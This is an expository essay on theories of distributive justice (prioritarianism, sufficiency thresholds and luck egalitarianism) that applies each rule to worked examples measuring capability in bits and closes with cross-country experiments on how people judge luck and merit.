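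In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) calls the difficulty of stating the claim precisely the "content problem". She notes that prioritarians have increasingly responded by applying their extra weight to the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale. She calls this "a retrograde step" and thinks it produces a different theory, one that the ordinary intuition about helping the worse-off does not support. That intuition concerns how badly off people are, which a scale built from gambles need not measure.

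Parfit replied in 2012 that the objection would also apply to egalitarians, who likewise believe that a smaller benefit can do more to improve an outcome if it goes to someone worse off. If nobody could distinguish the size of a benefit from its contribution to the goodness of the outcome, egalitarians and prioritarians could disagree with utilitarians only about which benefits were larger. This strange conclusion makes the objection harder to accept, but Parfit only assumed that the distinction holds and said that he would not try to show it.

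The encyclopedia's reply is that a theorist must choose the measure of well-being on its own merits, without rigging it to match a moral ranking. Given such a measure, f(x) and x are different quantities, and prioritarians and utilitarians disagree about real cases. This reply works only if such a measure exists. Greaves denies that it does in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, where she argues that "well-being" has no precise quantitative meaning of its own, so the scale derived from choices under risk cannot be inaccurate.

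Some prioritarians also deny that rational choice under risk reveals the size of benefits. A rational person might give more weight to a possible loss than to a possible gain that would change her well-being by the same amount. If so, the gamble scale reflects both how good outcomes are and how cautious she is. John Harsanyi defended utilitarianism by arguing that a society that ranks risky options rationally, and respects each person's prospects, must add up well-being. If rational people are cautious about well-being itself, the same argument yields a concave sum, which gives extra weight to benefits to the worse-off. But that weight then comes from people's caution about their own lives, not from Parfit's thought that the worse-off have a stronger moral claim.

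### Weighting bits instead of well-being

Capability seems to offer a way around the dispute, because attitudes to gambling don't affect how many bits a person has. Parfit allowed that benefits might be improvements in health, education or "range of opportunities", and cited Sen's work on capability as an example. If x is capability in bits, f(x) differs from x, and the claim that a bit counts for more at level 1 than at level 8 has a clear meaning.

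The clear meaning is not a justification. Parfit's reason for extra weight applies to equal benefits, and an extra bit may not be equally beneficial at every level. Going from two reachable outcomes to four may transform someone's life, while going from 256 to 512 may matter little. A utilitarian would then also favor people with the fewest options, and ξ would partly measure the declining usefulness of options. Alternatively, the first few doublings may do little until a person can reach something worth having. Extra weight on those bits would then favor gains that matter less to the people who get them.

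The choice of unit raises the same problem. A person who can reach N outcomes has a level of x = log₂ N bits. The Kolm–Pollak function −2^(−ξx) then equals −N^(−ξ), which ranks distributions the same way as the Atkinson function of N with γ = 1 + ξ, so ξ = 1 in bits is the same rule as γ = 2 in outcomes. The plain sum of bits matches the Atkinson function with γ = 1, so a rule that gives no priority among bits does give priority among outcomes. Two people who agreed on every ranking could still disagree about whether the plain sum gives priority to those with least, and to settle it they would have to know how much a bit is worth to the person who gains it.

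## The case for giving everyone enough

Sufficientarians think that poverty is bad because poor people have too little, and that once everybody has enough it does not matter who has more. Under strict equality and the priority view, distribution still matters even among people who are all doing very well.

Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, count Karl Marx's principle of distribution according to need and Bertrand Russell's 1918 proposal for a basic income among the forerunners of the view that everyone should have enough. The modern debate began with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1987 essay *Equality as a Moral Ideal*. Frankfurt's alternative to economic equality was the "doctrine of sufficiency", which holds that what matters morally about money is that everyone has enough of it. In the essay, he wrote that inequality among people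 who all have enough is of "no moral consequence". He softened this slightly in *On Inequality* (2015), calling it a matter of "no special or deliberate concern". He could still favor reducing inequality for other reasons, such as its bad effects.

### Ten people and forty units

Frankfurt imagined ten people who each need at least five units of a resource to survive, but only forty units are available. Equal shares give everyone four units, and all ten die. If eight people get five units each, those eight survive.

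The case depends on a step in the value of the resource. The first four units do nothing on their own, and the fifth saves a life. Frankfurt called such steps utility thresholds, and he used them against the utilitarian argument for equal incomes, which assumes that an extra dollar always does more good for a poorer person. Where there are steps, a transfer can be useless, because someone who goes from one unit to two will still die.

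This case is a strong objection to equal shares of a resource, but it gives less support to sufficiency. Utilitarians and prioritarians would also save the eight, since doing so saves eight lives and leaves the other two no worse off. Most egalitarians would agree, because they value survival as well as equality. Frankfurt's more distinctive claim is that inequality does not matter among people who have enough, and the case cannot test it because nobody in it has more than they need.

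### Enough capability

Having enough money does not guarantee having enough capability, as Sen's example of the disabled person shows. Contentment, where Frankfurt set his threshold, does not guarantee it either, because people can become content with very little. Several philosophers have therefore stated the doctrine in terms of capability.

Nussbaum's ten central capabilities are life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; living with other species; play; and control over one's environment. Each has its own threshold, set at what a person needs for a life of human dignity. Someone who can eat only enough to stay alive falls below the threshold, because that is not a fully human way of eating. Nussbaum allows no trade-offs among the ten, so a government cannot justify censorship by providing good hospitals.

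Nussbaum gives institutions the main responsibility for getting people to the thresholds. As Kelleher describes her view, institutions should fairly impose on everyone a duty to support everyone's capabilities up to the minimum. Kelleher objects that this assumes what Nussbaum needs to show, namely that institutions can reasonably demand so much from the people who would have to provide the support.

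Anderson derives her threshold from citizenship. According to the Diversity Reading List's summary of her 1999 article *What is the Point of Equality?*, she holds that people are entitled to whatever they need to escape oppressive social relationships, and to the capabilities necessary to take part as equal citizens in a democracy. The guarantee lasts a lifetime, so a law-abiding citizen does not lose it by making a bad decision. Some of these capabilities, such as the vote, have to be equal, but others do not. A citizen needs to read well enough to follow a public debate, but not as well as a law professor.

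The political theorists Axelsen and Nielsen say in *Freedom from Duress* (2015) that people have enough when they are free from significant pressure against succeeding in the central areas of life. In law, duress is pressure severe enough to reduce a person's guilt, such as a serious threat. Axelsen and Nielsen extend the term to poverty, ill health and exclusion, when these would hold back any normal person. Their standard concerns opportunities, so someone who turns down a good chance of an education is not under duress.

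Axelsen and Nielsen defend limiting sufficiency to central areas of life by comparing two imaginary societies. In Succeedia everyone has enough health, education, political freedom and respect. In Squandaria many people lack some of these, but superb opportunities to count blades of grass bring their welfare up to the same level as in Succeedia. Axelsen and Nielsen think Succeedia is clearly better. A claim of justice gives other people a duty, so it has to rest on a reason that anyone could recognize as relevant, such as the need for health rather than a taste for counting grass.

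Nielsen and Axelsen (2017), in *Capabilitarian Sufficiency*, add that "enough" means different things for different capabilities. For nutrition, housing and health, it means a decent absolute level. For political influence and social status, it means a roughly equal share, because these, like the power of a vote, depend on what other people have. Education falls in between because everyone needs a decent level, but a qualification is worth less in the job market when competitors have better ones. Justice therefore also requires that such outside pressures do not stop people from using what they have learned.

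Inequality in one capability can also leave people short of another. Nielsen and Axelsen cite work by the epidemiologist Michael Marmot, who found that people with less autonomy and social participation than their fellow citizens have worse health. They conclude that many of the inequalities egalitarians condemn are cases of people having too little, so they can object to most of the inequalities that trouble egalitarians in practice. But the more capabilities depend on relative position, the closer their rule comes to equality. The two views still disagree about option 2 if A's three extra bits don't leave B and C short of any central capability.

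### Compassion and the super-rich

Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, reached sufficiency through objections to the priority view. In one case, ten poor people are at level 1 and 15,000 rich people are at level 98. A planner can raise each poor person to 51, or give each rich person a very good chocolate, which raises that person to 99. Crisp gives the step from 1 to 2 a weight of 100, the next step 99, and so on. Helping the poor then scores 37,750, and the chocolates score 45,000.

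A prioritarian can reply by using steeper weights. With the Kolm–Pollak function and ξ at 1, the chocolates would be the better choice only if there were more than about 3 × 10³⁰ rich people. But the priority view gives every gain some weight, so a large enough number of chocolates would always be the better choice.

Another repair is to give each additional well-off person less weight than the one before. Crisp tests this with the Beverly Hills case, in which 10 rich people are at 80 and 10,000 super-rich people are at 90. A planner can give fine wine to either group, raising each member by two units. If the weight falls quickly enough, the wine goes to the 10 rich people. Crisp finds this absurd. He sees no reason to favor the rich over the super-rich even if the groups were the same size, and he concludes that above a certain level, being worse off than someone else gives nobody a special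 claim.

This last step is open to question, because a prioritarian could say that there is a reason to favor the rich over the super-rich but that it is too weak to notice. With ξ at 1, a gain at level 80 has 1,024 times the weight it would have at level 90, but far less than a trillionth of the weight it would have at level 1.

Crisp explains the threshold using Adam Smith's idea of an impartial spectator, who imagines being in the position of everyone affected. Utilitarians in effect assume a benevolent spectator, who cares equally about every benefit. Crisp's spectator is also compassionate, and so especially concerned about people who are badly off. This spectator would still want to cure a very well-off person's headache, but out of ordinary benevolence, without giving the cure extra weight.

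The resulting principle gives nontrivial benefits to people below the threshold absolute priority over benefits to people above it. Critics of thresholds attack this priority. Below the threshold, benefits matter more the worse off the recipients are, the more recipients there are, and the larger the benefits are. Above it, nobody has priority.

### The positive and the negative thesis

The philosopher Paula Casal distinguished two claims in the doctrine of sufficiency. The positive thesis is that getting people to the threshold is especially important, and the negative thesis is that distribution above the threshold does not matter.

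Few people reject the positive thesis. Egalitarians and prioritarians can accept it, since they already want to help people who are badly off. Nussbaum accepts it but does not commit herself to the negative thesis. Anderson also accepts it, but she still objects to inequality among people who have enough if it lets some of them dominate others. Frankfurt, Crisp, and Axelsen and Nielsen hold both theses. Liam Shields replaces the negative thesis with a weaker "shift thesis", under which inequalities above the threshold still matter, but much less.

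People who accept the negative thesis can still disagree about what it implies. Suppose the threshold is one bit, so that everyone has enough in all four options. Crisp thinks it plausible to maximize the total above the threshold, which would rank option 4 first, with its 11 bits. Axelsen and Nielsen say that inequalities above the threshold are no longer a matter of justice, so a council may choose any of the four options for other reasons.

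### Counting heads and adding up shortfalls

People who agree that everyone should have enough can still disagree about which way of falling short is worst. If the threshold is three bits, or eight reachable outcomes, none of the four options gets everyone there. A planner could minimize the number of people below the threshold, their total shortfall in bits, or the sum of their squared shortfalls.

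| Option | Levels | People below 3 | Total shortfall | Total of squared shortfalls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 9, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Moving from option 2 to option 3 gives B one bit and takes one from C. Option 3 leaves fewer people short, and total shortfall is the same in both. Option 2 is better if we square each shortfall before adding them, because squaring gives more weight to C's loss, which leaves C two bits short.

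Economists use the same three calculations to measure poverty. In 1984 James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a family of measures with the formula

P = (1/n) × the sum of ((z − x)/z)^α over everyone below z

where z is the poverty line, x is a person's income and n is the size of the population. When α is 0, P is the share of people who are poor. When α is 1, it is the average shortfall as a fraction of the poverty line, counting people above the line as having none. When α is 2, it gives extra weight to people far below the line. Replacing income with capability reproduces the three rankings in the table, because dividing by z and n changes every option's score in the same proportion.

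Counting heads doesn't account for how far people fall below the threshold. It ranks option 4 above option 1, although B and C are short in option 1 and fall further in option 4. The philosopher Robert Huseby, a sufficientarian, rejects counting heads as a guide to policy. Squared shortfall works like the priority view below the threshold and gives no weight to gains above it, so option 2 would score the same if A had nine bits instead of five.

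In Frankfurt's case, ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, and only 40 units are available. Whether a rule favors saving eight of them can depend on whether it measures resources or capability. Measured in resources, the total shortfall is 10 whether the planner gives everyone four units or gives eight people five. The total of squared shortfalls is 10 for equal shares and 50 for the split that saves eight people, so a rule that minimizes it favors letting everyone die. If shortfalls are measured in capability instead, and the dead have none, both totals are lower when eight people are saved. Strict equality of capability would still favor letting all ten die.

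Chambers and Ye (2023) showed in *Haves and Have-Nots* that the only way to rank outcomes that satisfies three conditions is to count how many people meet some standard. The first condition is that it does not matter who holds which level, and the second is separability. The third is that, if everyone starts at the same level and making one person worse off makes the outcome worse, then also changing a second person's level cannot make the outcome better than it was at the start. Basili and colleagues point out that none of these conditions mentions a minimum, so a rule that counted how many people stay under a wealth limit would also meet them.

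Chambers and Ye also suggest treating the threshold as random and calculating the expected number of people who reach it, which brings sufficiency close to the priority view. Suppose a planner thinks there is a one-half chance that one bit is enough, a three-quarters chance that two bits are, and in general a chance of 1 − 2^(−x) that x bits are. The expected number of people with enough is then three minus the sum of 2^(−x) across the three people, which is 2.47 for option 2, 2.25 for options 1 and 3, and 2.00 for option 4. This is the same ranking that Kolm–Pollak gives with ξ at 1. Someone who only wants as many people as possible to have enough, but who does not know how much that is, can therefore make the same choices as a prioritarian. This depends on thinking that lower thresholds are more likely than higher ones. A planner who was nearly certain that the threshold was three bits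 would still choose option 3.

### Thresholds for several capabilities at once

Most of these rules assume that capabilities can be measured on a single scale, which Nussbaum rejects. Basili and colleagues avoid this assumption by giving each capability its own ordered list of levels and describing a person by her level in each. A threshold system is a set of such combinations of levels, none of which is at least as high as another in every capability. A person has enough if, for at least one combination in the set, she matches or exceeds its level in every capability.

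For example, suppose health and schooling each have levels from 0 to 3, and the two threshold combinations are health 2 with schooling 1 and health 1 with schooling 3. Someone with health 3 and schooling 1 has enough, and someone with health 1 and schooling 2 does not. Nussbaum's view corresponds to a system with one combination that sets a minimum for every capability. With more than one combination, extra schooling can partly make up for poorer health, which she would not allow.

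Basili and colleagues consider rules that sort people into those who have enough and those who don't, and impose three conditions. Gaining capability never moves a person from having enough to not having enough, each person's result depends only on their own capabilities, and the same standard applies to everyone. None of these conditions involves a threshold, but the rules that satisfy them are exactly the threshold rules, leaving aside rules under which everyone always has enough or no one ever does. The second and third conditions imply that there is one list of capability combinations that count as enough for anybody. By the first condition, any combination at least as high as one on the list is also on it. Since there are finitely many combinations, the list has lowest members, and these are the thresholds.

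The second condition excludes standards that compare people with one another. The philosopher Philippe Van Parijs discusses one such standard, under which a person fails if somebody else has at least as much of every capability and more of at least one. If this standard were applied to levels in bits, all three people would pass in option 1, but B and C would fail in option 2, even though their own levels are the same in both options.

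Basili and colleagues consider several ways to rank outcomes in which some people lack enough. One is to count the people who lack enough, and the others are based on gaps. A person's gap is the number of steps from her combination of capabilities to the nearest threshold combination, where each step is one level of one capability. The gap includes steps down from capabilities in which she exceeds that combination, so extra schooling can, oddly, put her further from having enough. If the only threshold is health 2 with schooling 1, someone with health 0 and schooling 1 has a gap of two, while someone with health 0 and schooling 3 has a gap of four. Counting only the steps up would solve the problem.

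One of their gap rules minimizes the sum of people's gaps. It is the only ranking that does not depend on who has which gap, always counts a smaller gap as an improvement, and orders two outcomes the same way after a person's gap is increased by the same amount in both. The last condition rules out extra concern for people far below the threshold, since only the change in each person's gap can matter.

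Another rule minimizes the largest gap first, and then the next largest. Its characteristic condition is roughly that narrowing the largest gap never makes an outcome worse, even if one other person's gap widens by more, as long as that person's gap ends up no wider than the largest gap was. With a threshold of three bits, this rule ranks the four options 2, 1, 3, 4, the same order as leximin. Squared shortfall also gives that order. In general, raising the exponent above two moves the ranking toward the largest-gap rule, much as raising ξ moves the Kolm–Pollak ranking toward leximin.

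Basili and colleagues think a society can use a threshold system to judge whether everyone has enough without using a sufficientarian rule to decide whom to help first. Frankfurt also kept the two questions separate. A council could accept three bits as the test of success, find that all four options fail it, and then choose among them by leximin or even by the plain sum.

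## Equal opportunity and responsibility for one's choices

Suppose A, B and C each have three bits of capability, and C knowingly gambles two of them and loses. If the council does nothing, the result is option 3, with levels (3,3,1). The council could instead take one bit each from A and B to bring C up to two bits, which produces option 1. Strict equality and leximin both favor option 1, whether C gambled the two bits away or lost them to an illness.

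Luck egalitarians think the difference matters, because someone who falls behind through a free and informed choice may have no complaint. Their view began as a response to critics of equality. Roemer and Trannoy (2013), in *Equality of opportunity*, agree with conservatives who object that equal welfare fails to hold people responsible for their choices. In *Luck egalitarianism*, Brouwer and Kloeg (2025) recount a similar objection to Rawls's theory, that it requires transfers to people whose need comes from avoidable idleness. Ronald Dworkin answered this objection in two articles in 1981. In G. A. Cohen's view, this did egalitarians a great service, because it made choice and responsibility, the strongest idea their right-wing opponents had, part of their own theory. Anderson coined the name "luck egalitarianism" in 1999 to attack the view, and Dworkin rejected the label.

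### Brute luck and option luck

Dworkin distinguished two kinds of luck. Option luck is how "deliberate and calculated gambles" turn out, when someone accepts a risk that she should have anticipated and could have declined. Brute luck covers risks that are not deliberate gambles. An investor whose shares fall has bad option luck, and someone hit by a meteorite has bad brute luck. Most luck egalitarians want governments to compensate the meteorite victim but not the investor. Dworkin opposed compensating gamblers who lose because people who choose a safer life give up the chance of winning in exchange. Taxing lucky gamblers to repay unlucky ones would also take away the prospect that led people to gamble.

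The chance to buy insurance can turn brute luck into option luck. A person who goes blind from a genetic condition has bad brute luck. If she could have bought insurance and chose not to, her financial loss counts as option luck, because declining insurance is itself a gamble. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck*, this holds only if suitable insurance was available at a reasonable price. Nobody can insure against being born with few talents, so Dworkin asked what insurance people would buy if they knew their ambitions but not which talents or disabilities they would have. The answer guides how much society should transfer to people who are unlucky.

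Many cases fall between the two. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a farmer can choose between a 75 percent risk of losing the crop to frost and a 70 percent risk of losing it to a flood. If the farmer risks the frost and loses the crop, most of the loss is bad brute luck, because the other choice was nearly as dangerous.

Philosophers also disagree about whether responsibility depends on choice or on control. Brouwer and Kloeg give the example of Bert, a reckless motorcyclist who has an accident that would have happened even if he had ridden carefully. He chose to be reckless but had no control over whether the accident happened. He should therefore bear the burden of his injuries if responsibility depends on choice, but not if it depends on control.

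### What people should have equal opportunity for

In 1989 Richard Arneson proposed equal opportunity for welfare. He pictured each person's life as a tree of possible choices, each with an expected level of welfare. Opportunities are equal when everyone's best course of action offers the same expected welfare, as does everyone's second-best and so on, and when people are equally able to find and follow these courses. Someone who then chooses badly and ends up with less welfare has no claim to more. This avoids the objection that equal welfare would subsidize people who deliberately develop expensive tastes.

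Arneson also saw that a person can be responsible for a taste without being responsible for what it costs. In one of his examples, a woman chooses to cultivate a love of leisure driving because she reasonably expects gasoline to stay cheap, but by bad luck the price soars.

Cohen's alternative, published the same year, was equal access to advantage, which includes welfare, resources and abilities. Like Sen, Cohen thought that a very happy man who cannot walk still has a claim to a wheelchair, so welfare cannot be all that matters. Another man can move his arms well but is in severe pain afterwards, and he needs expensive medicine. He lacks no ability to move, so his claim to help rests on the pain, and welfare matters too. Cohen preferred "access" to "opportunity" because a person who is too weak or too slow to use an opportunity still has it, in the usual sense of the word, but lacks access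 to what it offers.

Cohen thought that some unchosen costs are not bad luck. A religious believer may feel guilt she never chose, but because she would not give up the convictions that cause it even if she could, Cohen concluded that she is not owed compensation. In his view the main distinction for egalitarians is between choice and luck, though Knight, in a survey of luck egalitarianism, shows that Dworkin, Arneson and Cohen disagreed about where to draw the line and what to equalize.

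### Two objections to equal capability

In 1990 Cohen criticized both Rawls's and Sen's accounts of what to equalize. He argued that Sen used "capability" for two different things: what people can do with goods, and what goods do for people whether or not they do anything themselves. A baby whose parents feed it, for example, becomes well nourished without exercising any ability. Cohen called this second benefit "midfare", since it comes between having goods and getting utility from them. Sen replied to objections of this kind that a public program that keeps people free of malaria serves their freedom, because it gives them the life they would choose. But Cohen's objection is harder to answer when capability is measured in bits, because a well-fed baby can bring about hardly any more outcomes than a hungry one.

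Dworkin argued in *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) that equality of capability is not a distinct ideal. If it means that people should be equally able to achieve happiness and self-respect, it is equality of welfare, which has the problem of expensive tastes. If it means that differences in what people can achieve should come from their choices and personalities, and not from differences in wealth, health or talent, it is equality of resources, because he counted health and talent as resources.

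Sen answered in *The Idea of Justice* that resources matter because of what people can do with them, so capability would be the more basic concern even if the two ideals required the same policies. There is also reason to doubt that they would. Where custom keeps women from cycling, a man and a woman with identical bicycles have equal resources but unequal mobility. Dworkin could treat the custom as a separate injustice, but a measure of capability includes the loss directly.

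### Options already allow for choice

Equal capability is already a kind of equal opportunity, because capability measures people's options and not their results. It therefore leaves more room for choice than welfare or income does. A government that equalized capability would have no reason to compensate someone who could have traveled but chose to stay at home.

But some choices reduce a person's later options, as when someone leaves school early, spends her savings or loses a bet. A measure of her present capability does not show why she has fewer options. An egalitarian then has to decide whether the person is owed new ones.

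One answer is to equalize capability once, at the start. Peter Vallentyne argues that justice requires equal initial prospects. On this view, if two people have the same opportunities and the same risk of malaria, justice does not require compensating the one who catches it. This spares everybody the cost of compensating for every misfortune. But a caste society that assigned babies to castes by a fair lottery could also give everyone equal initial prospects, and it hardly seems just.

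The other answer is to equalize capability at every moment. People could then never lose options through their own choices, because the government would keep replacing the lost options, partly at the expense of people who had been more careful. Luck egalitarians mostly want a rule in between, which replaces options lost through bad brute luck but not those lost through bad choices. This requires a way to tell how much of a person's position is due to choice.

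### Roemer's method

The economist John Roemer designed a method for equalizing opportunity that governments could apply to statistics. In *Equality of opportunity* (Roemer 2002), the planner first chooses an outcome, such as earning power or life expectancy. The planner then lists people's circumstances, which are influences society does not hold them responsible for, such as their parents' income. People with the same circumstances belong to the same "type". Roemer defines effort as what people do toward the outcome and can properly be held responsible for.

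Comparing effort directly would be unfair, because circumstances affect how hard people try. Children in poorly funded schools tend to leave school earlier, and no individual child is responsible for that pattern. Roemer therefore ranks each person's effort only against others of the same type. Two people at the 60th percentile of their types count as having tried equally hard, even if one studied many more hours.

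The planner then tries to give people of equal rank equal outcomes. Because no policy is likely to achieve this at every rank, Roemer takes the outcome of whichever type does worst at each rank and looks for the policy that maximizes the average of these outcomes.

In an example from Roemer, effort is spread evenly between 1 and 2 in an advantaged type and between 0.25 and 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. To complete the example, suppose the types are the same size, a person's capability in bits is twice her effort plus whatever public spending adds, and the government can afford to add an average of one bit per person.

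| Rank within type | Effort, advantaged | Effort, disadvantaged | Bits with equal spending, advantaged | Bits with equal spending, disadvantaged | Bits under Roemer's policy, both types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1.10 | 0.35 | 3.2 | 1.7 | 2.45 |
| 50th percentile | 1.50 | 0.75 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 3.25 |
| 90th percentile | 1.90 | 1.15 | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.05 |

With equal spending, the advantaged type is 1.5 bits ahead at every percentile. Roemer's policy closes the gap by adding 1.75 bits for each disadvantaged person and 0.25 for each advantaged person. Within each type, the person at the 90th percentile is still 1.6 bits ahead of the person at the 10th. The disadvantaged person at the 90th percentile and the advantaged person at the 10th make almost the same absolute effort (1.15 and 1.10), but the disadvantaged person ends up with 4.05 bits and the advantaged person with 2.45.

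Roemer describes the method as egalitarian about circumstances and utilitarian about effort. Suppose a reform gave one bit to everyone in the top half of each type and took half a bit from everyone in the bottom half. Roemer's method would count this as an improvement, although maximin would reject it. So a planner who follows Roemer does not mind how large the gaps due to effort become.

The planner does not have to observe effort. If everyone of a type faces the same policy, and more effort always leads to a better outcome, a person's rank by outcome within the type is also her rank by effort. But everything the planner has not listed as a circumstance, including luck, then counts as effort. If the types reflect only parents' income, the effects of race, sex and natural talent count as effort. Roemer calls this a politically conservative assumption, because it leads to less compensation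 than disadvantaged people should get. Dividing people into more types helps, but it requires a lot of data. In *Epistemological Issues in the Theory of Equality of Opportunity*, Roemer (2024) says that Sweden's population register allows more than a thousand types, and that hardly any other country has such good data.

Roemer also argues that children are not responsible for what they do before an age of moral consent. If that age is 16, everything a person did before then counts as a circumstance. Someone who left school at 15 would therefore have a claim to new options as an adult, and Roemer accepts that this has radical implications for redistribution.

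The philosopher David Jenkins objects that effort may not be comparable between people in radically unequal circumstances. Ranking also corrects only for the typical effect of circumstances, as one of the encyclopedia's examples shows. Adam has little talent and makes little effort, but would have worked hard if he were talented. Claude has equally little talent and works hard anyway. If talent defines the types, Adam ranks below Claude, even though his lack of effort is due to his lack of talent. Rewarding people for the effort they would have made in other circumstances would help Adam, but people who actually worked equally hard would then get different rewards.

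### Adding responsibility to the other rules

Responsibility is not a complete rule for distribution. Someone who sets aside losses due to choice still has to decide whether to deal with other losses by equality, priority, sufficiency or maximizing the total. A sufficientarian could hold that having too little is unjust only when it is not the person's own fault. Few do, because most sufficientarians think people are entitled to a minimum however they use their freedom.

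Arneson combined responsibility with priority. In his view, a gain matters more the worse a person's lifetime prospects are and the more she deserves it. A simple version multiplies each person's term in the Kolm–Pollak total by a number from 0 to 1, with 1 for someone who is not responsible for her position and 0 for someone fully responsible. The table applies this to C, who gambled away two bits, with ξ at 1. The lowest total in each column is best.

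| Option | Levels (A, B, C) | C counts fully | C counts half | C's claim set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 5, 2, 2 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 9, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Option 3 is best once C's claim is set aside. It is also best for A and B under leximin, and under sufficiency with a threshold of three bits. Luck egalitarians can reach the same result without weights, because A and B are equal only in options 1 and 3, and both have more in option 3. Cohen would also consider option 1 unfair, since he thought equality could be as unjust as inequality when it is "in disaccord with choice".

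Option 3 wins only if priority is strong and C's claim counts for almost nothing. Even if C does not count at all, ξ must be above about 0.69. If ξ is 1, C must count for less than an eighth as much as A or B, and C must count for less than a fifth as much whatever the value of ξ. An arbiter who thought C only somewhat less deserving would still choose option 2.

All-luck egalitarians, such as Shlomi Segall and Carl Knight, would not dismiss C's claim, because they regard bad option luck as just as unfair as bad brute luck. C was responsible for gambling but not for losing, since another gambler who did the same might have won. All-luck egalitarians can still refuse to compensate someone who burns down her own house, because that loss did not result from luck.

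Others would ask how free C's choice was. Someone who makes a risky bet because it is their only way to pay for medicine is in a different position from someone who bets for fun, and a luck egalitarian may think that in an unequal society few losses are entirely the loser's own responsibility. Either way, the council needs to know how C came to have one bit. It cannot learn this from present capability levels, which is also a problem for any AI objective that depends only on them.

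### Harshness and intrusive judgments

Anderson's best-known objection concerns an uninsured driver who causes an accident by making an illegal turn. Emergency workers learn that he is at fault and uninsured, and leave him to die by the road. She argued that Eric Rakowski's version of luck egalitarianism would count this as just. The economist Marc Fleurbaey had made a similar objection in 1995 with a motorcyclist who knows the risks, rides without a helmet and is badly hurt. Fleurbaey thinks justice requires helping him, because nobody should end up very badly off, even through their own choices. In effect, this adds a sufficiency threshold to luck egalitarianism.

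Some luck egalitarians accept that the driver has no claim of justice, but reply that people should still help him out of charity. On this view, it would be wrong to let the motorcyclist die, but unfair for him to demand that others pay for a gamble he chose to take without insurance. The driver would be saved, but his treatment would depend on other people's kindness.

A second reply is that responsibility for a choice need not mean responsibility for all its consequences. Rakowski thinks people should bear whatever follows from their gambles, but luck egalitarians can adopt a different "principle of stakes", a rule about which consequences people should bear. They could hold that people should bear only the consequences they deserve, or those it is best for society that they bear. On the first view, a driver who makes an illegal turn might deserve a fine but not death. Brouwer and Kloeg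 give the example of Agnes, who is injured rescuing her neighbor from a burning house. On a simple reading of Dworkin, she has bad option luck and must pay her own medical bills because she accepted the risk, but both alternatives would help her.

A third reply is that the state can insure everybody. Knight argues that luck egalitarianism itself requires public insurance. Vallentyne thinks justice permits the state to tax people with good option luck to compensate those with bad option luck, and requires it when doing so makes everyone's initial opportunities more valuable. The state must announce the scheme before people gamble. A society of cautious people might well prefer this, and the motorcyclist would then get treatment as a right.

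Arneson also argued that the objection applies to Anderson's own lifetime guarantee, which protects people no matter how often they behave foolishly. The higher its threshold, the more that careful people have to pay for those who repeatedly fall below it.

Fleurbaey later proposed "fresh starts" for people who regret their past choices. Someone who wasted her twenties and now wants to train as a nurse would get some of the opportunities she would have had if she had chosen differently. He argues that holding people forever to choices they no longer endorse restricts their freedom for the rest of their lives. But money kept back for fresh starts reduces what everyone can have at the beginning. People who expect a fresh start may also take more risks, and some may pretend to regret choices they enjoyed.

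Giving C a fresh start would mean restoring some of the lost bits if C had given up gambling, and would favor options 1 and 2 over option 3. In *Rethinking Compensation for Bad Luck*, Lamont Rodgers (2022) makes a related proposal for brute luck, arguing that the most important thing is for people to have opportunities to make up for their losses.

Anderson also charged that luck egalitarians make "demeaning and intrusive judgments" of people's capacity to exercise responsibility. Jonathan Wolff argued that claimants would have to make shameful revelations. An unemployed person would need "to make out a convincing case that one is a failure" by showing that she cannot find work when others easily can. Luck egalitarians can reply that this humiliation further harms people who are already unlucky, which is a reason not to ask for such revelations. They can also say that fairness is one value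 among several and has to be balanced against respect.

Roemer replies that governments can apply his method without questioning anybody. In one of his examples, rich people get cancer, while poor people get both cancer and tuberculosis. A health ministry that wants to equalize life expectancy between rich and poor can spend more on treating tuberculosis, and clinics can treat everyone with the same disease alike. If the ministry needs private information about how people live, it can collect it from a small random sample. This answers the charge of intrusion for policies that target whole groups, but it does not help an official who must decide whether a particular person, such as C, gambled or was unlucky.

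### How people treat luck and merit

Economists have tested whether people share these views by letting them decide how to divide other people's earnings. For *Cutthroat capitalism versus cuddly socialism*, Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden recruited 1,334 online workers to do short tasks and paired them so that one worker in each pair initially got $6 and the other nothing. About 1,000 people in the United States and 1,000 in Norway then acted as impartial spectators. Each saw one pair and could leave the money as it was or move any part of it to the other worker, and the researchers paid the workers accordingly.

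The researchers randomly assigned each spectator to one of three treatments. In the luck treatment, spectators were told that a lottery had decided who got the $6. In the merit treatment, they were told that the more productive worker had earned it. The efficiency treatment also used a lottery, but half of any money the spectator moved was lost.

The researchers measured inequality by the Gini coefficient, which here is 0 if the two workers get equal amounts and 1 if one gets everything. The coefficient averaged 0.43 for the divisions Americans chose and 0.24 for those Norwegians chose. Changing the source of inequality from luck to merit raised the coefficient by about 0.20 in the United States and 0.15 in Norway, while the cost of redistribution made little difference in either country.

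*Fairness Across the World* (Almås, Cappelen and colleagues, 2025) extended the experiment to more than 65,000 people in 60 countries. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in September 2026. Spectators in this version chose among three divisions. Il Sole 24 Ore's *A global geography of justice* gives the amounts and the average results.

| Treatment | Possible divisions | Average Gini |
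|---|---|---|
| Luck | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 each | 0.366 |
| Merit | $6 and $0, $4.50 and $1.50, or $3 each | 0.678 |
| Luck, with costly redistribution | $6 and $0, $3.60 and $1.20, or $2 each | 0.417 |

Spectators accepted 85 percent more inequality when it came from merit, but only 14 percent more when half of the transferred money was lost. How the inequality arose mattered much more to them than efficiency, which economists usually give as the main reason to tolerate inequality.

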